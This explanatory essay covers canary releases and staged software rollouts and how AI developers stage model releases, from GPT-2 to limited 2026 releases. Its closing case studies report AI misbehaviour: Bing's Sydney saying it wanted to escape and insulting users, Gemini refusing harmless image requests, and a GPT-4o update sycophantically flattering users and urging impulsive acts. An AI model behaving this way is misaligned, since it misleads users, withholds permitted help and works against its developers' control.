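# Canary releases and staged software rollouts as precedents for AI deployment

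## How canary releases and staged rollouts work in software

A staged rollout releases a software change to successively larger groups of users or machines, with a decision before each expansion about whether to continue. It often begins with a canary release, a partial, time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before the rollout proceeds. If the new version does worse than the old one, they return the service to the old version, which is called a rollback. The method was developed for ordinary software, but AI developers now release models in similar ways.

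The name comes from the practice of taking caged canaries into coal mines to detect gas. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) credits the idea to the physiologist John Scott Haldane and dates it to 1913, though other accounts put it earlier. A canary is smaller than a miner and breathes faster, so the gas overcomes the bird first. The analogy is imperfect because users who receive a canary release are no more sensitive to faults than anyone else. They only receive the release earlier, and they reveal a fault only if it occurs among them.

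In software, the term spread with continuous delivery, the practice of automating builds, tests and deployments so that a team can release at any time. Jez Humble and David Farley described canary releases in their book *Continuous Delivery*, and *Canary Release* (Sato, 2014) gives a short account that lists the synonyms "phased rollout" and "incremental rollout". The practice was some years old by then. The company IMVU, for instance, had pioneered a system that monitored business metrics and automatically rolled back a release when they fell by a statistically significant amount.

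### Why release in stages

Testing before release does not find every defect. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's 2018 workbook on site reliability engineering (the company's discipline for running large services), explains that test environments differ from production (the live system that serves users) and that tests probably do not cover every scenario. Some defects will therefore reach production, and a release that goes everywhere at once exposes all users to them.

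Most trouble also starts with a change. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of the company's outage reports from 2010 to 2017, lists new program versions as the trigger for 37% of outages, configuration changes for 31%, and hardware for 2%. It therefore makes sense to watch a service closely just after changing it. An engineer who does so also knows when and where the change was made, which is an advantage over monitoring for trouble in general.

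Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a typical sequence. Engineers install a new server program on a few machines in one datacenter and observe it for a set period. If they see no problems, they install it on every machine in that datacenter, observe again, and then install it worldwide. Other companies choose the first group differently. Sato mentions random samples, single regions, and Facebook's practice of showing new versions to its own employees first. Whichever group goes first, the rule for handling problems is the same. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* tells engineers to roll back first and diagnose afterward.

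### The error budget

Google's chapter on canarying works through a small example. Suppose a new version has a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. If the team deploys it everywhere, 20% of all requests fail. If the team sends it only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is

20% × 5% = 1%.

The defect is just as bad for the people who meet it. There are one-twentieth as many of them.

How much that matters depends on the error budget, the amount of failure a service may have in a period while still meeting its reliability target. The budget is 1 minus the target, so a 99.99% availability target leaves a budget of 0.01%. Over a 30-day month with even traffic, that is about 4.3 minutes of total failure. A release that breaks 20% of requests everywhere would use up the month's budget in about 22 minutes. If the same release reached only 5% of traffic, it would take a little over seven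 hours, which is usually long enough for somebody to notice. Google lets development teams launch freely while budget remains. Once it is gone, Google freezes all changes to the service except urgent security and bug fixes until the budget recovers.

With a canary, the team therefore uses a small, known part of its permitted failure to learn how the new version behaves under real use. Google concedes that the model is crude because it assumes uniform load and counts only unavailability.

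Sending only a small share of traffic to the canary protects users, but it also makes a defect harder to see in the service's overall figures. A canary that fails on 20% of requests may raise the overall error rate to only 1%, which can look like ordinary noise. Engineers therefore have to separate the figures by version and compare the canary's error rate with the old version's near-zero rate. SRE Weekly's *Issue #496* reports a related complaint from the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein that a slow rollout can make a problem harder to detect.

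### Size, duration and metrics

A bigger canary gives a clearer signal but harms more people if the release is bad. Running the canary for longer makes it more likely to include unusual requests and busy hours, but delays the next release. A team that ships daily cannot run week-long canaries without overlapping them, which Google strongly advises against because one canary can contaminate another's results. Performance faults tend to appear only under heavy load, so a version may pass a canary at three in the morning and then fail at noon.

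Choosing metrics is difficult. For a web service, Google prefers error codes and response time because users notice both. Processor use is a poorer guide because it can rise without hurting anyone, and operators learn to ignore a canary that keeps raising false alarms. Limits that are too loose let bad releases through. Google suggests perhaps a dozen metrics at most, and Davidovič and Beyer, writing about the company's internal canary system, remark that good indicators of health are "surprisingly rare". Even a sensible metric can give a misleading result if its time window is wrong. For example, an errors-per-hour figure used to judge a 30-minute canary will include errors from before the canary began.

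Engineers can ease these conflicts by monitoring different signals as the rollout grows. The first stage can be tiny if they check only for crashes and failed requests, which take little data to detect. In later stages, with more traffic, they can track slower or noisier signals such as queue length.

Engineers also need a baseline to compare the canary with, ideally the old version running beside it over the same period (Google also calls this the control). Comparing the service before and after the change is risky because usage varies by hour and day of the week, so a Monday release might be compared with Sunday's traffic. Even when the two versions run side by side, they may share databases or caches, so a bad canary can degrade both and leave no visible difference between them. Google therefore recommends checking absolute targets too.

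Canarying resembles the A/B test that product teams use to choose between two designs, and Google calls it "effectively an A/B testing process". Sato prefers to keep the two separate because a canary is used only to detect whether something has broken and should finish in minutes or hours, while an A/B test may need days to reach statistical significance.

### Installing code without releasing it

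In the methods described so far, installing a new version also releases it to users. A feature flag separates these steps by adding a switch to the software that turns a feature on or off for chosen users, while the software is running and without installing new code.

Flickr's *Flipping Out*, a December 2009 post on the photo-sharing site's engineering blog, describes an early version of feature flags. Flickr's developers all worked on a single copy of the code and sent it to the live servers several times a day, including unfinished features. Each unfinished feature sat behind a condition that was false on the live site and true on the developers' machines. To launch a feature, someone changed "false" to "true", which activated code that might have been on the servers for months. Flickr also had switches for individual users, which it called flippers. It restricted these to its development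 team because half-built code could corrupt data. Flags accumulate, so developers must remove the old code path after each launch, and Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, advises teams to limit how many flags they keep.

A dark launch runs new code on real traffic without showing users the result. Facebook used one in 2008 to prepare its chat service, which would go from no users to 70 million almost overnight. The test began in February of that year, according to slides by Facebook's engineers hosted by ProcessOne (2025). According to Facebook (2008), ordinary Facebook pages connected to the chat servers, queried them for which friends were online and simulated sending messages, without displaying anything on the screen. The engineers found and fixed faults under close to the full load before chat was available to users.

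Dark launches do not work for every feature. Kitchen Soap's *convincing management that cooperation and collaboration was worth it* (2012) recounts that Flickr could launch a redesigned homepage dark ten days early, but not a feature for tagging people in photos, because that feature needed data that did not exist until people used it.

Traffic copying, which Google calls teeing, is closely related to canarying. The system sends a copy of each incoming request to the new version, while the user receives only the old version's response. The new version's response is logged or discarded, though engineers can compare the two. This tests the new version on representative requests without exposing users to its mistakes. It works less well when requests change something. For example, if the two versions share a cache, each request warms the cache for its duplicate, which makes the new version look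 faster than it is. Copied traffic also cannot show how users would have reacted to the new version's responses, because they never saw them.

### Kayenta, step by step

For a long time, engineers judged whether a canary was healthy by looking at graphs, which is slow and makes it easy for them to see what they hope to see. In 2018, Netflix and Google released Kayenta, an open-source tool that automates this judgment and works with Spinnaker, a system for managing deployments.

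*Introducing Kayenta*, by Kaul and Phillips, describes a setup in which the operator sends a small share of traffic, say 1%, to two new groups of servers, typically three in each. One group runs the new version, and the other, called the baseline, runs the same code and configuration as production. The rest of production continues unchanged.

A server that has run for weeks has full caches and a different pattern of memory use, so a newly started canary would look worse beside it even with identical code. Davidovich and Chamley (2019), in *Canary analysis*, therefore recommend that the baseline, a set of fresh servers running the old version, match the canary in start time, number of servers, and type and amount of traffic, so that only the version differs. They also recommend at least 50 readings of each metric. At one reading a minute, that takes 50 minutes, and an analysis with several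 runs can last for hours.

Kayenta then passes the readings to a program called a judge. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* sets out what the default judge does.

First it cleans the data. It drops missing values or, if the operator chooses, replaces them with zero, which makes sense for an error count because a missing value there usually means no errors. It can also remove extreme outliers.

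Next the judge compares canary and baseline on each metric separately, using the Mann-Whitney U test. The test in effect pairs every canary reading with every baseline reading and counts how often the canary's is higher. If the versions behave alike, that should happen about half the time. The test does not require the readings to follow a bell curve, which server data seldom do. The judge also uses this comparison to estimate the typical gap between the two groups, with a 98% confidence interval. It treats the gap as real only if the whole interval lies outside a tolerance band, which extends a quarter of the estimated gap on either side of zero. For an estimated slowdown of 40 milliseconds, the band runs from −10 to +10, so an interval from 15 to 65 would count as a change, but one from 5 to 75 would not.

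The judge then labels the metric "High" if the canary's values are significantly higher than the baseline's, "Low" if they are significantly lower, and "Pass" if it detects no significant difference. Operators can specify that only one direction matters and can set a minimum size of change. A Pass does not rule out a real difference. In one of Spinnaker's worked examples, response time rises by 23%, above the operator's limit of 20%, but the metric still passes because the readings are too noisy to establish the increase.

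The last step is to calculate the score, which is the percentage of metrics that passed in each group, averaged across groups by weight. Suppose an operator puts ten metrics in one group and sets the thresholds at 75 for a marginal result and 95 for a pass. If nine metrics pass and the tenth, response time, is rated High, the score is 9 ÷ 10 × 100 = 90. That is marginal, so the pipeline can refer the decision to a person. With a score of 95 or more, the canary would have gone ahead automatically. A score below 75 would have been a failure and triggered a rollback.

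The same readings can produce a different result under other settings. If the operator had marked response time as critical, and the increase exceeded the critical limit, the score would drop to 0 regardless of the other nine metrics. If response time shared a group with one other metric, and the remaining eight formed a second group of equal weight, the groups would score 50 and 100 and the average would be exactly 75, just enough to count as marginal. Choosing the settings therefore takes a good deal of judgment before any data arrive. Ten independent tests at 98% confidence would also flag at least one metric by chance in about 18% of comparisons between identical versions, though the tolerance band removes some of these false alarms. Davidovich and Chamley suggest checking for them by running the analysis on two copies of the same version.

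Google's internal system, the Canary Analysis Service, returns only pass or fail, and one failed check fails the whole evaluation. By 2018 it was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It learns what is normal for each service from past results, so a user who keeps retrying a dangerous release can train it to accept that release, as Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge. Some users have ignored a failed canary and pushed a broken release.

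### Evidence of benefit, and a release without stages

Evidence from Waze and Google suggests that canary releases prevent outages, but both companies were assessing their own tools. Waze, a navigation company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich and Chamley, who report the figure, do not explain how Waze arrived at it, and Davidovich worked there. Google struggled to produce a similar estimate because nobody can observe how bad a prevented outage would have been. Its team instead studied large outages that its canary system could have stopped but did not. Davidovič and Beyer believe the system has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, and they report that groups at Google that do not use it have noticeably more of them, although those groups may differ in other ways.

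Skipping the stages can cause an outage. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe a configuration change that Google's engineers were "pretty sure" was harmless. The engineers pushed it to all of YouTube at once and disabled the service for 13 minutes.

A far larger case followed in July 2024. It involved CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, security software that runs deep inside Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company already released new versions of the sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. But it also sent out frequent data files that specified new attack patterns for the sensor to detect. These files had to keep pace with attackers and went to customers without a staged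 rollout.

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released an update that crashed the machines that loaded it. The company reverted the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. Reverting the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had crashed, so Microsoft published instructions and scripts for repairing them by hand.

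CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had been in the sensor since February. A definition file listed 21 input fields for one type of pattern, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This caused no problems for months because every earlier pattern accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. One of the July patterns required a specific value in that field, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list of 20 inputs and crashed Windows.

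This was a latent failure, a fault that stays hidden in a system until certain conditions occur. Neither testing nor four successful live deployments in March and April had revealed it. A canary release in the spring would also have missed it, but one on July 19 would almost certainly have caught it, because the crash was immediate and unmistakable. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In response, CrowdStrike now sends such files to one group of customers at a time, with a waiting period after each.

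### The conditions the method needs

The July fault was almost perfectly suited to a canary release, except that it was hard to repair. Many faults are not suited to this method, which depends on five conditions. A rollout that lacks any one of them can go through every stage without protecting anyone.

- The failure must be frequent enough to occur within a small group in a short time. Google, in *Testing for Reliability*, describes a canary as not really a test at all, since it only exposes new code to whatever traffic arrives, and some new faults escape it.
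- It must appear quickly, before the decision to expand. A fault that waits for an unusual input or a busy season will outlast any canary of ordinary length.
- Someone must be measuring it. A canary judged on crashes and response time will pass a version that quickly and reliably returns wrong answers.
- Engineers must be able to attribute it to the change. This is hardest when one user's request silently damages data that another user reads later, because the error may then surface among people still on the old version.
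- Rollback must undo the harm, or at least stop it. Sato notes that software on users' own computers and phones is difficult in this respect, because the developer has less control over which version they run, and that changes to databases need special care.

Google's calculation assumes that the last condition holds. It measures harm in failed requests, which fall in proportion to the traffic exposed and stop when the old version is restored. A footnote to the chapter excludes incidents such as data leaks from the analysis. A canary serving 5% of traffic can still leak an entire customer database, and restoring the old version does not undo the leak.

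## Choosing who gets an AI model first

Engineers planning a canary release mainly decide how much traffic to send to the new version. AI developers have more choices to make when staging a release, and what they learn from it depends on those choices.

The nearest equivalent to a canary release is to limit the number of users, which shows how a model behaves in ordinary use if those users resemble the rest. A developer can also choose particular kinds of users. Its own staff can report faults in detail, and outside security experts can look for dangerous abilities, but neither group uses the model as the public would. The developer can also hold back features, such as fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) or tools that let a model run programs, and study the model by itself before people connect it to other things.

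A developer can also add forms of access in steps. It might start with a chat page, later let other companies' software call the model, and perhaps eventually publish the model for download. Each step reveals more of what people will build and leaves the developer with less control. Finally, a developer can release smaller, weaker models before the strongest one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

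### GPT-2, one size at a time

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The model came in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In February 2019 the company published only the smallest. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model in November.

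OpenAI called this staged release. It wanted time between stages to assess each model, debate its effects and watch what people did with it. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the full model, but expected the delay to keep their number small at first.

During those nine months, four research institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on telling the model's text from human writing. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what the other two found:

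- At Cornell, Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article and showed people the most readable results. Readers found the 355-million version's text credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was around 75%, much the same as for real Times articles. In a follow-up without the hand-picking, the gap between the two largest models was smaller than the gap between the 355-million and 774-million ones.
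- A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. The model quickly picked up each ideology and wrote consistent text in it. An existing detector caught only a small share of this text, but it almost never mislabeled human writing. Even one or two flagged posts in a hundred would therefore be grounds for suspecting an account.

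OpenAI also monitored online forums, where it found people discussing misuse but little sign that they could carry it out. The discussion had declined by mid-May. By November, OpenAI had seen "minimal evidence of misuse" and released the full model. This evidence mostly covers amateurs because state-backed groups are much harder to observe, as Solaiman and colleagues concede.

A canary release gives the actual new version to a few people, whereas OpenAI gave everyone a weaker model at each stage, so it could learn about the 1.5-billion-parameter model from public use only indirectly. Results from a smaller model can be a poor guide to a larger one. One OpenAI detector, trained on text from the smallest model, was about 99% accurate on that model's text but about 79% accurate on the largest model's. Some findings did carry over. Tests for gender, racial and religious bias showed no significant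 difference between the two largest models, although the largest was more receptive to a language in a non-Latin script.

The partners came closer to being a canary group, because OpenAI was already sharing the two largest models with them in May. But they were researchers looking for problems rather than ordinary users. OpenAI also could not roll back the release at any stage, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

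*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarizes the largely negative academic reaction, which was that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract media attention. The online magazine The Gradient published both an open letter asking for the model, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, and a rebuttal, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, which disputed the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

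Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University raised a more practical objection in *OpenGPT-2*, that delaying a release works only if the model is hard to copy. They then published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version before OpenAI released its version. By November OpenAI accepted that keeping GPT-2 secret was no longer workable. A company canarying its own website never has this problem, because no outsider can launch the new version to everyone during the canary.

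### From closed to open

Later developers mostly kept their strongest models on their own computers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges the possibilities in six levels:

1. Fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Gradual or staged release.
3. Hosted access, usually through a simple page where people type requests and read answers.
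4. Access through an interface that other software can call (an API), sometimes with extras such as fine-tuning.
5. Downloadable, where people can run the model themselves but the developer may withhold other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open, with every component available.

The more open levels on the list make outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control, while the more closed levels concentrate power in the few companies that can afford to build such systems. Staged release fits a little awkwardly in second place on the list, since it describes a path through the other levels. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 went from hosted access to an API after seven months. Solaiman finds that large companies moved toward the closed end from 2018 to 2022, especially after GPT-2.

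A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model (one that runs on computers its provider controls) and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the fullest argument for keeping models hosted. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them its weights. Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Developers who control only the information must either withhold so much that users cannot run the model or release enough that users can run it for anything. Microsoft's researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed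 to produce text, but users could find a substitute online.

A hosted service lets the developer control how people use a model, through its design or through access rules. To prevent a model from giving medical diagnoses, for instance, the developer could leave medical text out of its training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Neither control lasts if users can retrain or rebuild the model, so structured access also has to prevent modification and copying. Hosting also lets the developer monitor use, close accounts, and withdraw an ability that proves harmful.

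That last power makes a rollback possible, so structured access meets one of the conditions for a canary release. It also leaves the developer deciding who may use the technology. Shevlane answers that other bodies could make those decisions, or governments could regulate them.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's general policy is iterative deployment, releasing successive models early and learning from their use. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its 2023 statement about preparing for AI systems generally smarter than humans, argues that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, so it is difficult to plan without practical experience. A developer learns more by releasing weaker systems and correcting its mistakes. A gradual transition also gives people and governments time to adapt while the stakes are fairly low. OpenAI wants fewer situations where there is only "one shot to get it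 right". It says it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

In 2025, OpenAI restated the case in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It now expected powerful AI to arrive through a series of increasingly useful systems, not in a single jump, and concluded that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users or controlled settings, or release technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself.

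Under this policy, each stage brings a more capable model, and its users are in effect the test group for the next one. The evidence is therefore indirect, as it was with GPT-2. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

The 2025 statement described GPT-2 as a product of the older, discontinuous view, in which developers treat today's systems with caution out of proportion to their power. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the release, publicly objected that it was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). On his account, none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden jump. The 2019 documents support him on this point,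 since the dangers they name are fake news, impersonation and spam.

Brundage's larger worry was that if OpenAI came to see its past caution as a mistake, people who wanted to delay a release might have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without it, he feared, the company would "just keep shipping".

Others objected to the policy itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, told Nolan that it amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public" and could expose people to harmful capabilities before the developer had dealt with them. OpenAI had already partly answered this objection in *Language model safety and misuse*, which reviews two years of offering models to developers and researchers. Misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most, and OpenAI says it learned far more from deployment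 than it could have from research alone.

That is a good reason to test models in real use, but it doesn't settle how many people the test needs or whether they should know they are taking part. OpenAI itself has learned from a much smaller group. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how the company paused a model after limited internal use exposed failures its tests had missed.

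### The limited releases of 2026

In 2026 developers began to restrict some of their strongest models to selected outsiders, mainly because the models had become so good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first of three prominent cases. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that Anthropic had warned that malicious hackers might weaponize Mythos's ability to find flaws.

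In June Anthropic released two further models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to the public. Within days it took both offline to comply with a directive from President Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. The security expert Alex Stamos said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the directive, and that research on Fable showed no risks beyond those of other public models.

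On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the administration's request, limited it to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking systems and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. But it cited possible unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools, as one reason for a phased release. It also said that government approval of users should not become the long-term default, and it expected to widen access within weeks. An executive order Trump signed earlier that month provided for voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release.

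Google followed on September 30 with Gemini 4 Argon. According to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026), its staff had already used the model for some weeks, and the first outsiders to get it were a small group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. Google also took part in the government's voluntary process. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) explains that Google planned to admit AI Ultra subscribers once it considered the model robust enough. On October 13, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

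### A sample of the public, or people the developer trusts

These releases resemble canary releases because a small group gets the model first. But the developer chooses that group differently, which changes what the developer can learn.

Developers use a canary release to estimate how a change will behave for everyone, so the users who get it first have to be representative. Suppose one in fifty ordinary users would ask a new model about their medication. A random group of 10,000 people would include about 200 of them, enough for the developer to notice if the model often gave bad advice. A group of 20 security companies might include none, and adding another 20 would hardly help, because they would mostly use the model for the same work.

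Vetting, by contrast, keeps a dangerous ability away from most of the people who would abuse it and gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to look for them. How much this helps depends on how many flaws defenders can repair before access widens. With Argon, defenders had 13 days before the general release.

The same vetting makes the group a poor test of ordinary misuse, since the developer has chosen people who are unlikely to attempt it. A developer can ask trusted experts to attack its safeguards, but they will try only the attacks they can think of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on the prompts and tools people use with them.

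A developer could start with defenders, then give the model to a small random share of the public while everyone else stayed on the old model as a baseline, and then expand access. Google's plan to admit subscribers second partly follows this sequence, but people who pay for a premium plan are not a random sample either.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, should decide which people and organizations get early access, to widen the range of early uses. The board would also protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The government had some of this power in the Sol release, but for reasons of national security rather than to make the first group more varied.

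### What governance proposals ask for

Policy proposals mostly ask developers to match access to risk and say less about how to choose a test group. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a risk assessment determine whether and how a developer deploys a model. The outcome could be unrestricted release, release with safeguards, or no release. If important information about the model's abilities emerges later, the developer should repeat the assessment and update the safeguards. For the most capable models, the paper also suggests avoiding large jumps in capability between generations.

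Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, catalog the risk management measures available to developers, with a section on model release. They describe the measures without prescribing when to use them, and have put the catalog in the public domain so that standards writers can copy from it. They do think, however, that whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a moral question, and that under the EU's AI Act a company's safety team or managers should not settle it alone.

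The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might begin with vetted users and expand access as monitoring results come in. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote partly to meet the Code, says the company's safeguards take account of how it releases and distributes each model. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures.

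Staging arguably adds little. Most new models are only slightly more capable than ones already on the market, so introducing them slowly protects people from few risks they don't already face. A developer also has less need of a trial group if it tests thoroughly before release, monitors use and blocks misuse. The argument is weaker when those defenses are poor, or when a small gain in ability could make a catastrophe possible.

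Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. The more a new model differs from its predecessor, the less developers can rely on experience with the old model, and the more evidence they need from the first stage. OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol a "step change in capabilities" and released it first to about 20 customers.

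## What limited AI releases have caught and missed

Five episodes from 2023 to 2026 give some idea of how much an AI developer can learn from the first stage of a release. In four, faults reached the public, and the developer later explained what had gone wrong. In the fifth, OpenAI paused a model that only its own staff were using. Companies seldom publish the problems they catch, so these cases probably make first stages look less effective than they are.

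### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine as a limited preview. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days, describes the testers as a select set of people in more than 169 countries. Microsoft tracked how much they used the chatbot and how they rated its answers, and 71% gave the answers a thumbs up.

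Microsoft wrote that after 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company had not intended. That description understated how badly some conversations went. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts one published by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. The company expected most people never to see the problem.

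Two days after that post, on February 17, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns (a turn is one question and its reply) and each user at 50 turns a day. When it announced the caps, it reported that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A thousand conversations would therefore include about ten of that length, so a small team of testers could easily miss conversations that a preview in 169 countries was certain to include. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* reports that the fault had not shown up in internal testing. Microsoft kept the model in place and used the caps to prevent the long conversations in which it failed. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reports that Microsoft then raised the conversation limit in stages, to six turns within a week and eventually to 30.

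Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Even if he was right, a user in India had already reported them. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature codenamed Sydney there since late 2020, and on November 23, 2022, Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had turned rude and written "you are irrelevant and doomed". In *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, Willison (2023) found that the complaint described all the behavior that made news three months later. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they resemble what Roose and others saw.

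The complaint did not stop the launch, apparently because nobody involved in the launch had read it. Semafor reports that another forum user wanted the bot removed or completely fixed, and that the support agent who replied asked whether the post was about Bing. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's web services, tweeted in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases.

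Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint safety committee that was supposed to approve such tests. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. It is unclear whether Gupta was talking to GPT-4, because Microsoft has said only that the Indian tests began with "earlier models".

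### Gemini's images of people

A year later Google let users of its Gemini app generate pictures, including of people. About three weeks after the launch, posts spread online showing the app's pictures of subjects such as Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. The app also often refused to draw white people, as Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reports.

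In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) writes for Google that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, football players, but had not accounted for requests where a range makes no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google stopped the app from generating images of people and left the rest of it running, much as a software team would use a feature flag to disable one feature.

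Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, mentions no limited trial before the launch. A trial on a random 1% of users would very likely have included someone who asked for a picture of a pope or a soldier. But absurd pictures would not have shown up in error rates or response times, so someone at Google would have had to look at the pictures or read the complaints.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better launch processes and more testing. He aimed to relaunch the feature within weeks, but it took six months. In August 2024, Google's *New in Gemini* announced an early-access version for paying subscribers, starting in English. In October, every user got the new image model, but PhoneArena's *All Gemini users around the world get access to Imagen 3* notes that only subscribers could use it to draw people. According to the technology writer Tess Ryan, free users began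 to get that ability in February 2025, starting with English speakers in the United States.

### GPT-4o and the test that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o on a small number of ordinary users before releasing it widely, and the results were misleading. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

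OpenAI reviewed each update with automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced staff also talked with the model at length, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tracked false statements and deception, though more to follow progress than to stop a release. It then ran an A/B test on a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

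*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and tried a handful of the best on users. People preferred the answers from one version, which the staff called HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise users.

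Accounts differ on how clearly the team raised sycophancy as a concern. OpenAI says that some testers found the model slightly off but worried mainly about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no sycophancy test that could have confirmed or ruled out the problem, although its published guidelines discouraged the behavior and its competitor Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. OpenAI relied on its favorable metrics over a few people's impressions.

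The rest took less than a week:

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began the rollout, and on Friday it finished.
- Over the weekend it monitored early use while users complained loudly. One had asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and learned that it had potential.
- By Sunday, OpenAI accepted that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery.
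- On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

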